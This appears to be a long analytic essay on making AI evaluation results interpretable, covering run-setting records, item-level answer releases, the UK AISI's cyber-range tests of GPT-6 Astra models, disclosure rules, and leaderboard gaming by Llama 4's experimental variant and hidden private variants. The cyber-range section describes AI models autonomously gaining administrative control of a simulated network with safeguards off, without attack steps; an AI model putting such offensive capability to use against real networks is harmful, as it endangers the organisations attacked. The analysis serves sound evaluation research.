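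The 51.9% figure is 94 of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same model, benchmark and metric. It can't be generalised to all published scores, because those groups are a tiny fraction of the database and people may be more likely to retest a model when they doubt its score. Across all model-benchmark pairs with several reporters, only 7.2% had a large difference, presumably because most of those reporters had not used the same metric.

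The comparability rule also ignores sampling error. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, two runs of a model that gets about 77% right could differ by more than 5 points up to a quarter of the time by chance. The site wouldn't flag a 4-point difference on a test with 10,000 questions, though that difference would almost certainly be real. It also wouldn't flag scores of 1% and 5% on a very hard benchmark, even though one is five times the other. A better rule would compare the difference with its standard error, but in the average format, only 30% of records give the number of samples.

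Scores can also differ because different models were mistakenly matched under one name. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two groups may have tested different models. Such a flag is a reason to look at the two records, but not evidence that either evaluator made a mistake.

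### A new definition of reproducibility

The EvalEval Coalition later replaced the reproducibility rule with a list of eight items, set out in *How the four signals are computed*. The new items include the harness's version, the test questions used, the number of attempts, and how an agent handles a long conversation. Not every item applies to every run. For instance, the site no longer requires an output limit when the evaluator scored the model from the probabilities of its answers, as in the original MMLU test.

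The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that by November 2026 the site flagged 78% of 134,652 results, down from 96.5%. The drop doesn't show that reporting improved, because both the rule and the database had changed. For example, the rule used to require a temperature but now accepts any of several settings that control how the model selects words.

The new rule also has a loophole. If a record doesn't indicate whether the model worked as an agent, the site skips the items that apply only to agents. An evaluator who mentions using a scaffold but omits the number of attempts gets a flag, but might avoid it by leaving out the scaffold too.

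The site overstates the problem when it says that flagged results can't be independently rerun. The missing setting may be in the original paper, and a rerun with a sensible guess at the setting might still give nearly the same score. It would be accurate to say that the record doesn't contain enough information for a rerun.

### The case for publishing every answer

A complete set of run settings doesn't show whether the questions were good. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, argue that evaluators should publish the model's answer and score for every question unless there are legal or ethical reasons not to. Evaluators already produce this information in every run but usually discard it after calculating the average.

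One use is to find bad questions. Suppose that $x_i$ is a model's mark on question $i$, and $S$ is its total score. Across many models, the question's discrimination is the correlation

$$r_i = \text{corr}(x_i,\; S - x_i)$$

A high discrimination value means that models that do well on the rest of the test tend to get the question right. Jiang and colleagues calculated it for 567 MMLU questions and 66 models. One question had a value of 0.84, while two others had values near zero or below. On those two, some of the stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Such a question may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in its key. Kirgis and colleagues used the same pattern to find flawed tasks in τ-Bench.

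Answers can also show that a benchmark measures something other than what its name suggests. One task in bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, gives facts such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", and asks what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right. In one group, the correct answer was always "sheep", and in another it was almost always "wolf". Models therefore seemed to differ in which animals they tended to name as well as in how well they reasoned, which an average score would not have shown.

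These analyses need answers from many models to the same questions, in a common format. Jiang and colleagues built OpenEval, a database of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models, to provide them. It stores the original question separately from the text the model received, which would have helped readers of the two MMLU scores. It also stores the grading method with each score. *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* gives the example of a record in which GPT-4o graded an answer by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The record includes the checklist GPT-4o used, so an outsider could apply the same checklist with another judge.

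Publishing questions and answers risks leaking them into training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter out published questions more easily, and that evaluators could keep some questions private, delay publication or give access only to approved researchers. Filtering helps only if developers want to do it. The other measures work better, but they limit who can check the results. HAL's encrypted traces are a reasonable compromise.

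The other objection is the extra work. Evaluators would have to convert, check and upload their files, but they wouldn't need to rerun the models, which would usually cost far more. Every Eval Ever estimates that reproducing the results in its database would cost between $4,000 and $368,000, and considers the lower figure unrealistic. The estimate excludes agent tests, which can cost much more.

Publishing every answer wouldn't settle every dispute. For agents, a useful requirement would also have to cover the steps they took, as the lookups on SWE-bench showed, but records of those steps are larger and more likely to contain confidential information.

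### A simple record or a rich one

Hugging Face's Community Evals, a system for showing scores on a model's page, requires only a dataset, a task and a score for each entry. An entry can also link to the full record in Every Eval Ever, where a sceptical reader can find more detail if the record contains any. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that creates these entries for four benchmarks and checks whether the page already has a different score.

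The case for a simple format is that people may ignore a demanding one, as most developers of workflow software ignored CWLProv. Every Eval Ever has grown quickly, but mostly by collecting scores that others had already published, so its size is weak evidence that evaluators are willing to fill in even a short form.

A richer format need not take more effort if software fills it in. Inspect already saves the settings, software versions and transcripts, and an evaluator can convert them with one command. But for a score copied from an old paper, a richer format would only add empty fields. It makes sense to accept incomplete records of old results and ask for more detail on new runs, starting with the harness's own log and the file of individual answers. People would still have to write down what a harness can't record, such as how long they spent improving the prompts and why they chose their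 scaffold.

There is little evidence so far about whether any of this helps readers. Reuel and colleagues interviewed twelve evaluators and policy specialists and asked for their opinions of the website. The responses were mostly positive, and one policy specialist praised the time it saved. But the researchers recruited the participants through their own networks and did not test whether people drew more accurate conclusions with the cards than without them.

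## Restricted evaluations: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests and the rules on disclosure

The transcript of a successful run in a cyber test contains the steps for breaking into a network. Jiang and colleagues would like evaluators to publish every prompt and answer, but evaluators can't safely do that for cyber tests, so outsiders have to work from a description of the runs.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a description on 1 December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre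 helped review the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI told them only that objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the range has no deliberately planted way in.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times, and an infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

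Outsiders can do some checking even with these few figures. A model with a true success rate of 78% would solve twelve runs in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on this network is probably higher. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower its score only from 100% to 92%. Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours, so the "five hours" in Constantin's headline is presumably the fastest run. Someone who read only the headline would think the attack typically took about a third as long as it did.

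### What each condition rules out

Zorz lists the limitations that AISI states. For each of the main ones, the table gives the conclusions it rules out and the information that would help a reader interpret the results further. AISI could provide this information without including an attack method.

| Condition of the test | What the result doesn't establish | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | How far a member of the public would get with the model | The same test with safeguards on |
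| Automated protection ran, but no people or AI systems responded to incidents | Whether a security team would have stopped the attack | The time of each alert |
| A router error gave the models extra access at the start | Whether they could have broken in from outside | Whether each run relied on the error, and a rerun without it |
| One Windows security feature was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | Whether the attack would work on a fully protected, updated network | Whether each run relied on either weakness |
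| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Whether the attack would work on a typical company | Tests on other networks |

Because of the first condition, the result measures the model rather than the product. It is relevant to what OpenAI's own staff, or someone who removed or got around the safeguards, could do with the model. It is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do, as AISI says in its abstract.

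The lack of active defenders is harder to interpret. In a 15-hour attack, a security team might notice something and cut off access. If AISI published the time of the first serious alert in each run, an expert could estimate how long a team would have had to respond. But with no defenders to respond, stealth would have made little difference to the models' results. The alerts might make the attack look easier to detect than it would be if the models used stealthier methods.

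I think the router error matters most, because it changed the test AISI meant to run. It let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore good evidence about the later stages of the attack but weak evidence about the first. Doing twelve runs reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for the router error, because every run had the same error.

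AISI could publish whether each run used the extra access. If some runs succeeded without it, they would be enough to answer the original question. If every run used it, the transcripts couldn't show what would have happened without it, and AISI would need to fix the router and test again. Twelve more runs at the median price would cost about $2,000 in model use, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

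The goal was also narrow. Administrative control would give an attacker many options, but the test didn't require the models to find valuable research, copy it and leave unnoticed.

Other omissions could make the models look weaker than they are. AISI says that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which evaluators call "uplift". Measuring uplift requires a different kind of test, with human participants. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for public comments on a draft about how to conduct one.

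GPT-6.2 Astra solved every run, so improvements could only reduce the time and cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero shows only that it didn't solve the task within its limits, whereas a success stands regardless of the budget. Readers therefore need the token limit more to interpret that zero than to interpret the other models' perfect scores.

### Why the budget belongs in the record

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models from November 2025 kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and gained more from the extra tokens than older models did. Until recently, evaluators could reasonably assume that a larger budget wouldn't change the score much, because models got stuck early. AISI and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private cyber tasks with unusually large limits, 50 million tokens per attempt for AISI and 1,000 turns for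 Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If $s(B)$ is the success rate with budget $B$, then

$$s(B) \approx s(B_0) + b\,\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

where $B_0$ is a starting budget and $b$ is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so $b$ is about 5.4 points. The same model would score about 18% with 10 million tokens, and would need 200 million to reach 41%. The pattern has to stop somewhere, since no model can score above 100%, and AISI warns that its samples are too small for precise estimates. But it means that "5%" and "30%" could both be accurate scores for one model on one benchmark.

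The token budget can also distort estimates of progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Comparing an old model's horizon at 2.5 million tokens with a new model's at 50 million would overstate progress, because part of the increase would come from the larger budget.

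The 14-hour figure calls for some caution because it may be an extrapolation. In an analysis that used the lower limit, AISI said the longest task in its cyber suite was 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is outside the range it tested. Readers can notice this only if the record includes the range of task lengths as well as the budget.

Token budgets cut off long tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. The Last Ones, AISI's earlier and easier range, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. But more tokens don't help on every test, and on HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

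### What a token limit leaves out

"50 million tokens" is still an incomplete description because different software may count tokens differently, as the three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench Pro showed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with one scaffold, five attempts per task, and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. Their budget counted all of the tested model's input, output and reasoning tokens, but not the tokens of the model that graded some answers.

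They also had to decide what a model could do with its budget. When a conversation exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version of the test, it was told whether each answer was right and stopped after a correct one, while in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved. Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark, and feedback helped most on SWE-Bench Pro and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

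A score from the version with feedback may suit some uses better than others. An attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, so AISI's practice of telling models when they have solved a cyber task is fairly realistic. The same feedback would be less realistic in a test of medical advice, because a doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis can't keep telling it that it is wrong until it gets the answer right.

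An evaluator can also use 50 million tokens on one long attempt or on five attempts of 10 million each. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the tokens across attempts helped most on questions the model answered without tools, and least on tasks where it worked step by step in a computer environment. A record therefore needs to include the token limit per attempt, the number of attempts, the feedback, and the method for shortening long conversations.

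McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores as a curve over a range of budgets. Outsiders could draw much of this curve themselves from two harmless facts about each run, namely whether it succeeded and how many tokens it had used by then. For $N$ runs,

$$S(B) = \frac{\text{number of runs that succeeded within } B \text{ tokens}}{N}$$

Zorz's figures are enough to plot one point on the curve for Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had kept the 50-million limit from its earlier experiments, at most six of the twelve runs could have finished, and the model's perfect score would have fallen to 50% or lower. This assumes the model would have worked the same way under the tighter limit. If the scaffold displays the remaining tokens, the model might take fewer detours, which makes the calculation less reliable. The curve also can't extend above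 the evaluator's limit, because nobody knows when an unfinished run would have succeeded.

A budget can also be expressed in money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The success rate doesn't show this difference, because both models succeeded in every completed run. For tests with failures, Irregular suggests cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It tends to be high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and to rise again at very large ones, where the evaluator keeps paying for runs that won't succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra had no failures, so its cost per success is the average cost of a run.

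A record should include the token count as well as the cost, because prices change. The $168 works out to about $2.30 per million tokens, and a reader who has the token count can recalculate the total when OpenAI changes its prices. The $168 also excludes the cost of the staff who built and ran the range, and it is not the cost of attacking a real company.

AISI asks evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a tight budget. Some organisations already do this, but not consistently. None of these numbers would help anyone attack a network, so evaluators don't need to withhold them for safety reasons.

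### Three documents on disclosure

Developers' own evaluations raise the same problem, and the empty fields in Every Eval Ever suggest that a public form alone won't solve it. Three documents set out what evaluators should disclose, but they differ in status and audience.

| | EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | NIST AI 800-2 | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, July 2025 | Initial public draft of voluntary guidance, January 2026 | Proposal by researchers, August 2025 |
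| Who would follow it | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Anyone who runs automated benchmarks | Developers who publish reports on their models |
| Main reader | The EU's AI Office | Readers of the evaluator's report | The public |
| Transcripts | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs per relevant evaluation | No right for anyone to receive them | Full set not required |

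A developer that signs the Code agrees to send the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, a Model Report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also include any transcripts that are important for understanding the risk, and provide more random samples if the AI Office asks. The stated purpose is to make independent interpretation of the results easier, which is close to what reinterpretation means here.

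Five samples are enough to find a common problem but not a rare one. If a fault affects a share $p$ of the transcripts in a large evaluation, the chance that $n$ random samples include it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With five samples, the AI Office would have a 97% chance of seeing a fault that affects half the transcripts, but only a 41% chance if it affects a tenth. It would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault. On Zero Energy, where every run had the same router error, an expert might have noticed it from a single transcript. Being able to request more samples is therefore more valuable than the initial five. The samples must also be random, or the developer could choose five flattering transcripts.

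NIST released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, for comment until 31 March 2026, and describes the practices in it as preliminary. The draft covers AI agents as well as language models and has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In the third part, NIST asks evaluators to state their uncertainty and qualify their claims. For Zero Energy, that would mean writing "in every completed run, with safeguards off" instead of "can hack companies". The International Network leaves agent tests out of its own guidance and refers evaluators to NIST's draft for scaffolds and isolated environments, details that matter most in those tests.

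The third document is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It covers how a test relates to a threat, how evaluators built and graded it, how they elicited the model's performance, how well the model and comparable humans did, and how the evaluators interpreted the results. It is the most useful of the three for the public because it sets requirements for published reports. However, the first version applies to benchmarks in chemistry and biology. Most of the headings would suit a cyber range, but an evaluator would need to add conditions such as whether defenders were present and what access the model started with.

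None of the three documents would have forced AISI to disclose more about Zero Energy, because the Code applies to developers, the NIST draft is voluntary and American, and STREAM has no legal force. AISI disclosed the router error and the other limitations anyway. A developer with a commercial reason to omit such details will be a better test of these documents.

### What a regulator sees and what the public sees

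The AI Office can receive transcripts that would be dangerous to publish. For the public, signatories to the Code agree to publish a summary of their Model Report only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but it needn't contain samples.

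An official who reads five transcripts might find that a prompt was confusing or that a model ran out of tokens. A member of the public who has only the summary would learn about the problem only if the AI Office or the developer revealed it. Disclosure to a regulator can therefore improve decisions without making the published score easier to interpret. It also depends on the regulator having enough skilled people to read what it receives.

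Public documents have a different purpose, and NIST published a separate draft on them in July 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It would be sensible to give the public the conditions, limits and results of each run, and to give the regulator the transcripts as well. Evaluators should not treat a confidential report as a substitute for the public one, since much of the information readers lack is not confidential.

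### Reasons for withholding

Evaluators withhold material for four main reasons, and they don't all apply equally to Zero Energy.

The risk that test items leak into training data is a good reason to keep a range private while it can still distinguish between models. That reason weakens as models solve the range, and GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is already at the maximum. But AISI might still want to compare how efficiently future models solve it, and may reuse parts of it in later tests. Delayed publication would deal with leaks better than permanent secrecy, provided nothing else in the material is dangerous.

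Hazardous content is a stronger reason to withhold transcripts, and it may still apply after a delay. The models in this test developed new techniques while doing security research. If any of those techniques work against real products, publishing the transcripts could help attackers until manufacturers release fixes and users install them, which many organisations are slow to do. This risk justifies withholding commands, code and detailed reasoning, but not the number of runs, the token limit or the fact that a router was misconfigured.

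Transcripts can also contain trade secrets, such as a developer's hidden instructions or a scaffold it sells. An outsider should ask which file contains the secret. A developer may have a fair reason to conceal its prompt, but the reasoning-effort setting and the number of attempts would rarely help a competitor. Saying "we spent three weeks on elicitation and can't publish the prompts" is also much more informative than saying "our elicitation is confidential".

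Privacy hardly matters when the company is fictional and has no real users, but it would matter a great deal in an uplift study, where the transcripts include what human participants typed, or in tests built from customers' conversations.

### Redaction, vetted reviewers and secure environments

Redaction is the simplest alternative to withholding a whole transcript. An evaluator could remove the commands and code but keep the times, the token counts and a label for each stage. This would let outsiders see how long a model spent stuck, or whether it reached the limit. But whoever redacts the transcript also decides which evidence outsiders see. Redacting a τ-Bench transcript, for instance, might have removed the details that exposed the wrong answer keys. Redaction works best when the evaluator already knows what readers will ask, and in that case a short table may be safer and more useful.

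A provenance record can describe such a table without revealing the files behind it. For a cyber test, in simplified PROV, an evaluator could write:

```
entity(transcripts, [access="restricted", reason="attack methods",
                     checksum="..."])
entity(run-table, [access="public",
                   columns="outcome, tokens, hours, used-extra-access"])
activity(labelling, -, -)
used(labelling, transcripts, -)
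wasGeneratedBy(run-table, labelling, -)
wasAssociatedWith(labelling, evaluator, labelling-rules)
```

The first entry records that the transcripts exist and why readers can't have them. The last records which evaluator labelled the runs and which rules it followed, so that someone with access could check the labels later. An RO-Crate package could contain the public table and point to the restricted transcripts.

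Vetted outside reviewers could read the transcripts and ask whether the runs depended on the router error, whether the automated protection detected anything, and whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed for lack of tokens or for some other reason. In a similar step before the test, the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security of Zero Energy. That review covered the network's design and took place inside the British government, so it is not an independent check of the results.

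The main weakness of this approach is that the evaluator usually chooses the reviewers. A reviewer who hopes to be invited again may be reluctant to publish an embarrassing finding, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from doing so. An evaluator could reduce the problem by letting another body choose the reviewers and by agreeing in advance that they may publish their conclusions after a check for hazardous details.

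The Five Safes RO-Crate profile offers a third possibility. An outsider wouldn't receive the transcripts at all. To investigate the router error, for example, the process might go as follows:

1. The outsider submits a crate that requests an approved program, which searches each transcript for use of the extra access.
2. The evaluator's staff check the request against the rules for the data and approve or refuse it.
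3. The program runs inside the evaluator's secure environment.
4. Staff check that the output contains only a yes or no for each run and no attack details.
5. The outsider publishes the result in a crate that records the program and the approvals.

Unlike a private review, this lets readers see exactly what the outsider asked and which program produced the answer. Another expert could criticise the program without seeing the transcripts. This approach would also take little effort for simple questions, such as how many runs reached a limit.

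It would work less well for problems nobody has thought of, as the Git lookups on SWE-bench once were. A person may have to read freely to find those. Longer outputs also take more work to check, because an ordinary sentence about what went wrong could reveal how the attack worked.

Using the profile for AI transcripts would be an untested extension of a system designed for health research. I would start with the per-run table, which needs no new system, and use secure programs for specific follow-up questions. Vetted people should read a random sample of full transcripts, and more if they find anything odd. With any method, a checksum can show that the hidden files haven't changed since the evaluator published the record, but it can't show that they were accurate.

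## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: wrong model names, unreported runs and attested records

A record can also be false, vague or selective from the start. Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 involved a model name that readers could easily misunderstand and private tests whose scores nobody published.

Meta promoted the model with a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings $R$, so that model A beats model B with probability

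$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place. A week after the release, the version people could download ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The high rating belonged to a version that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of this version's contests, in which the model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with emoticons. When Arena adjusted for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth.

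Meta's announcement did attribute the 1417 to an "experimental chat version", and the leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name. But Meta didn't tell readers that the result did not apply to the model it released publicly, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

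The fall of 30 places probably overstates the difference between the two versions, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal ratings. Faulty hosting may also have lowered the released version's rating, since Meta said other companies' implementations still needed several days of work.

In PROV's terms, both versions are specializations of Llama 4 Maverick, and the rating belonged to only one of them. For a downloadable model, the record could have included a hash of the tested version's weights file. Anyone could then have hashed the released file and seen that the two hashes didn't match.

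Arena now has a similar requirement. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score at launch for a model not yet on general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The same policy let developers choose a system prompt for a public model, so identical weights could still have behaved differently on the site and elsewhere. The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence that allowed this.

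### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours. Most rival models scored around 2%. When Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

ARC Prize, which runs a different benchmark, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was not the version ARC Prize had tested in December. Dataconomy describes the public version as "tuned for chat/product use" and as having less computing power available.

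The computing budget is another likely cause. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do far more computation on each problem. On ARC Prize's benchmark, the December version's score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath limit tenfold in November 2025, to a million tokens per problem, so o3 probably had about 100,000 in April. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold.

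Epoch AI also suggests that different question sets could explain the gap, since OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. The question sets can't explain much of the gap by themselves. In Epoch AI's test, o3 solved 10% of the 290 problems, or 29. If OpenAI's 180 all came from the 300 problems in the main benchmark, at most ten of them were missing from Epoch AI's set. Even if o3 solved all ten, and OpenAI's set also included all 29 that it solved in Epoch AI's test, it would have scored 39 out of 180, or 22%. If the problems it solved were spread more evenly, its score would be close to 10%.

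The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap: OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI reported 11%. In a passage quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI suggests the scaffold, computing budget and question set as causes, but not a change of model. That makes the scaffold and budget more plausible causes for o3 too, although nobody has published the runs needed to tell the causes apart.

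OpenAI's announcement was selective but not false. The higher figure became the headline, although the published results also included a lower one that matched Epoch AI's 10%. A reader with both figures and their settings would have had a fair idea of what to expect from the product.

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath questions and has the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This access doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on the questions, and comparing o3's scores on those 50 with its scores on the rest would be a reasonable check. The comparison should use corrected questions, because *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI fixed or removed 147 of the benchmark's 350 problems in June 2026. For the same reason, neither of o3's two scores is a sound measure of the model's ability.

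### Twenty-seven private variants

A less visible problem with Llama 4's public rating was that developers could test private variants on Chatbot Arena and see their scores without having to publish them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind anonymous models. It found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before the Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the site's image leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic labs had none.

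Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of these companies, and they disclose this. They also tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their ratings differed by no more than expected from chance. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. In Arena's simulation, testing 50 identical variants gave an advantage of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which Arena said fresh votes would gradually remove.

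The sharpest disagreement was over a simulation by Singh and colleagues. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from 20. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. They also argue that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

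### The best of several equally good models

A short calculation shows how much luck alone can add. Suppose a developer tests $N$ variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of $\mu$, and that each measured rating has a standard error of $\sigma$. If the errors are independent, the expected value of the highest rating is

$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + \sigma\, m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For models of similar strength, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points, so $n$ votes give a standard error of roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. That is 11 points for 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena requires, and 6 points for 3,000.

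| Variants tested | $m_N$ | Expected gain with 1,000 votes each | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The last figure is close to Arena's 11 points, so the operators seem to be right about the size of the effect. A 100-point effect from ten variants would require the ratings to have a standard deviation of 65 points, most of it from real differences between the variants.

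The practice can still be harmful when the differences between variants are real. A variant can be better at winning votes without being more useful, as was apparently the case with the experimental Maverick. A gain of 22 points can also move a model past several competitors, since two identical copies scored 17 points apart with four models between them.

Suppose the developer publishes a perfect record of the winning run, with the exact weights, every prompt, every vote and the correct rating formula. That record would be identical if the developer had never tested another model, because the selection happened outside the run. A PROV record can leave out the other 26 runs and still be valid.

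New votes reduce the effect of luck, as Arena says. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the original 1,000, an expected gain of 22 points shrinks to about 7, and it disappears if only the new votes count. Arena therefore marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. But Willison objects that the community could still learn from the unpublished scores how well a company is doing at building useful models, and new votes don't reveal those scores.

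A fixed benchmark has no fresh votes. On a test of 198 questions where the standard error is 3 points, choosing the best of 27 equally good variants would add 6 points if their errors were independent. Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, however, which leaves less room for luck. If their scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected gain becomes

$$\sigma\, m_N \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

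*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured this correlation in a family of models based on Qwen2.5 and found 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. Those values would reduce the 6 points to 4.6 and 1.5, so a reader couldn't calculate the correction from the number of variants alone.

Yang and Chen instead calculate how many hidden variants there could be with a published lead still passing their test. With none, a lead must be about 1.6 standard errors to pass. With 27, 2.9 standard errors is enough however correlated the variants are, and a smaller lead may be enough if they are highly correlated. The calculation requires only the published results and an assumption about that correlation.

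They applied the test to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to pass even assuming no hidden variants. One of the other three leads, for third place, would fail if the developer had tested three or more variants. So for most neighbouring ranks on that leaderboard, sampling error alone is enough reason to ignore the order.

### Running the test inside secure hardware

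Some false records are easier to prevent than selective ones. A developer could claim that one set of weights produced a score when another did, or invent the score. If the weights are secret, outsiders can't check the claim by rerunning the test.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the benchmark in a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. This is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the owner of the machine. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and uses it to sign statements about the software inside. The process works as follows:

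1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement that contains a hash of the image and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature and the hash. The developer then encrypts the model's weights for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the code and questions.
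4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can tamper with the rest of the system. Only the overall score comes out.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the score, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights. The developer can also serve the model to customers from another enclave, which first checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that the tested model produced it. This step would have exposed the substitution on Chatbot Arena, which an attested score alone would not have done, because the score would have been genuine for the experimental Maverick.

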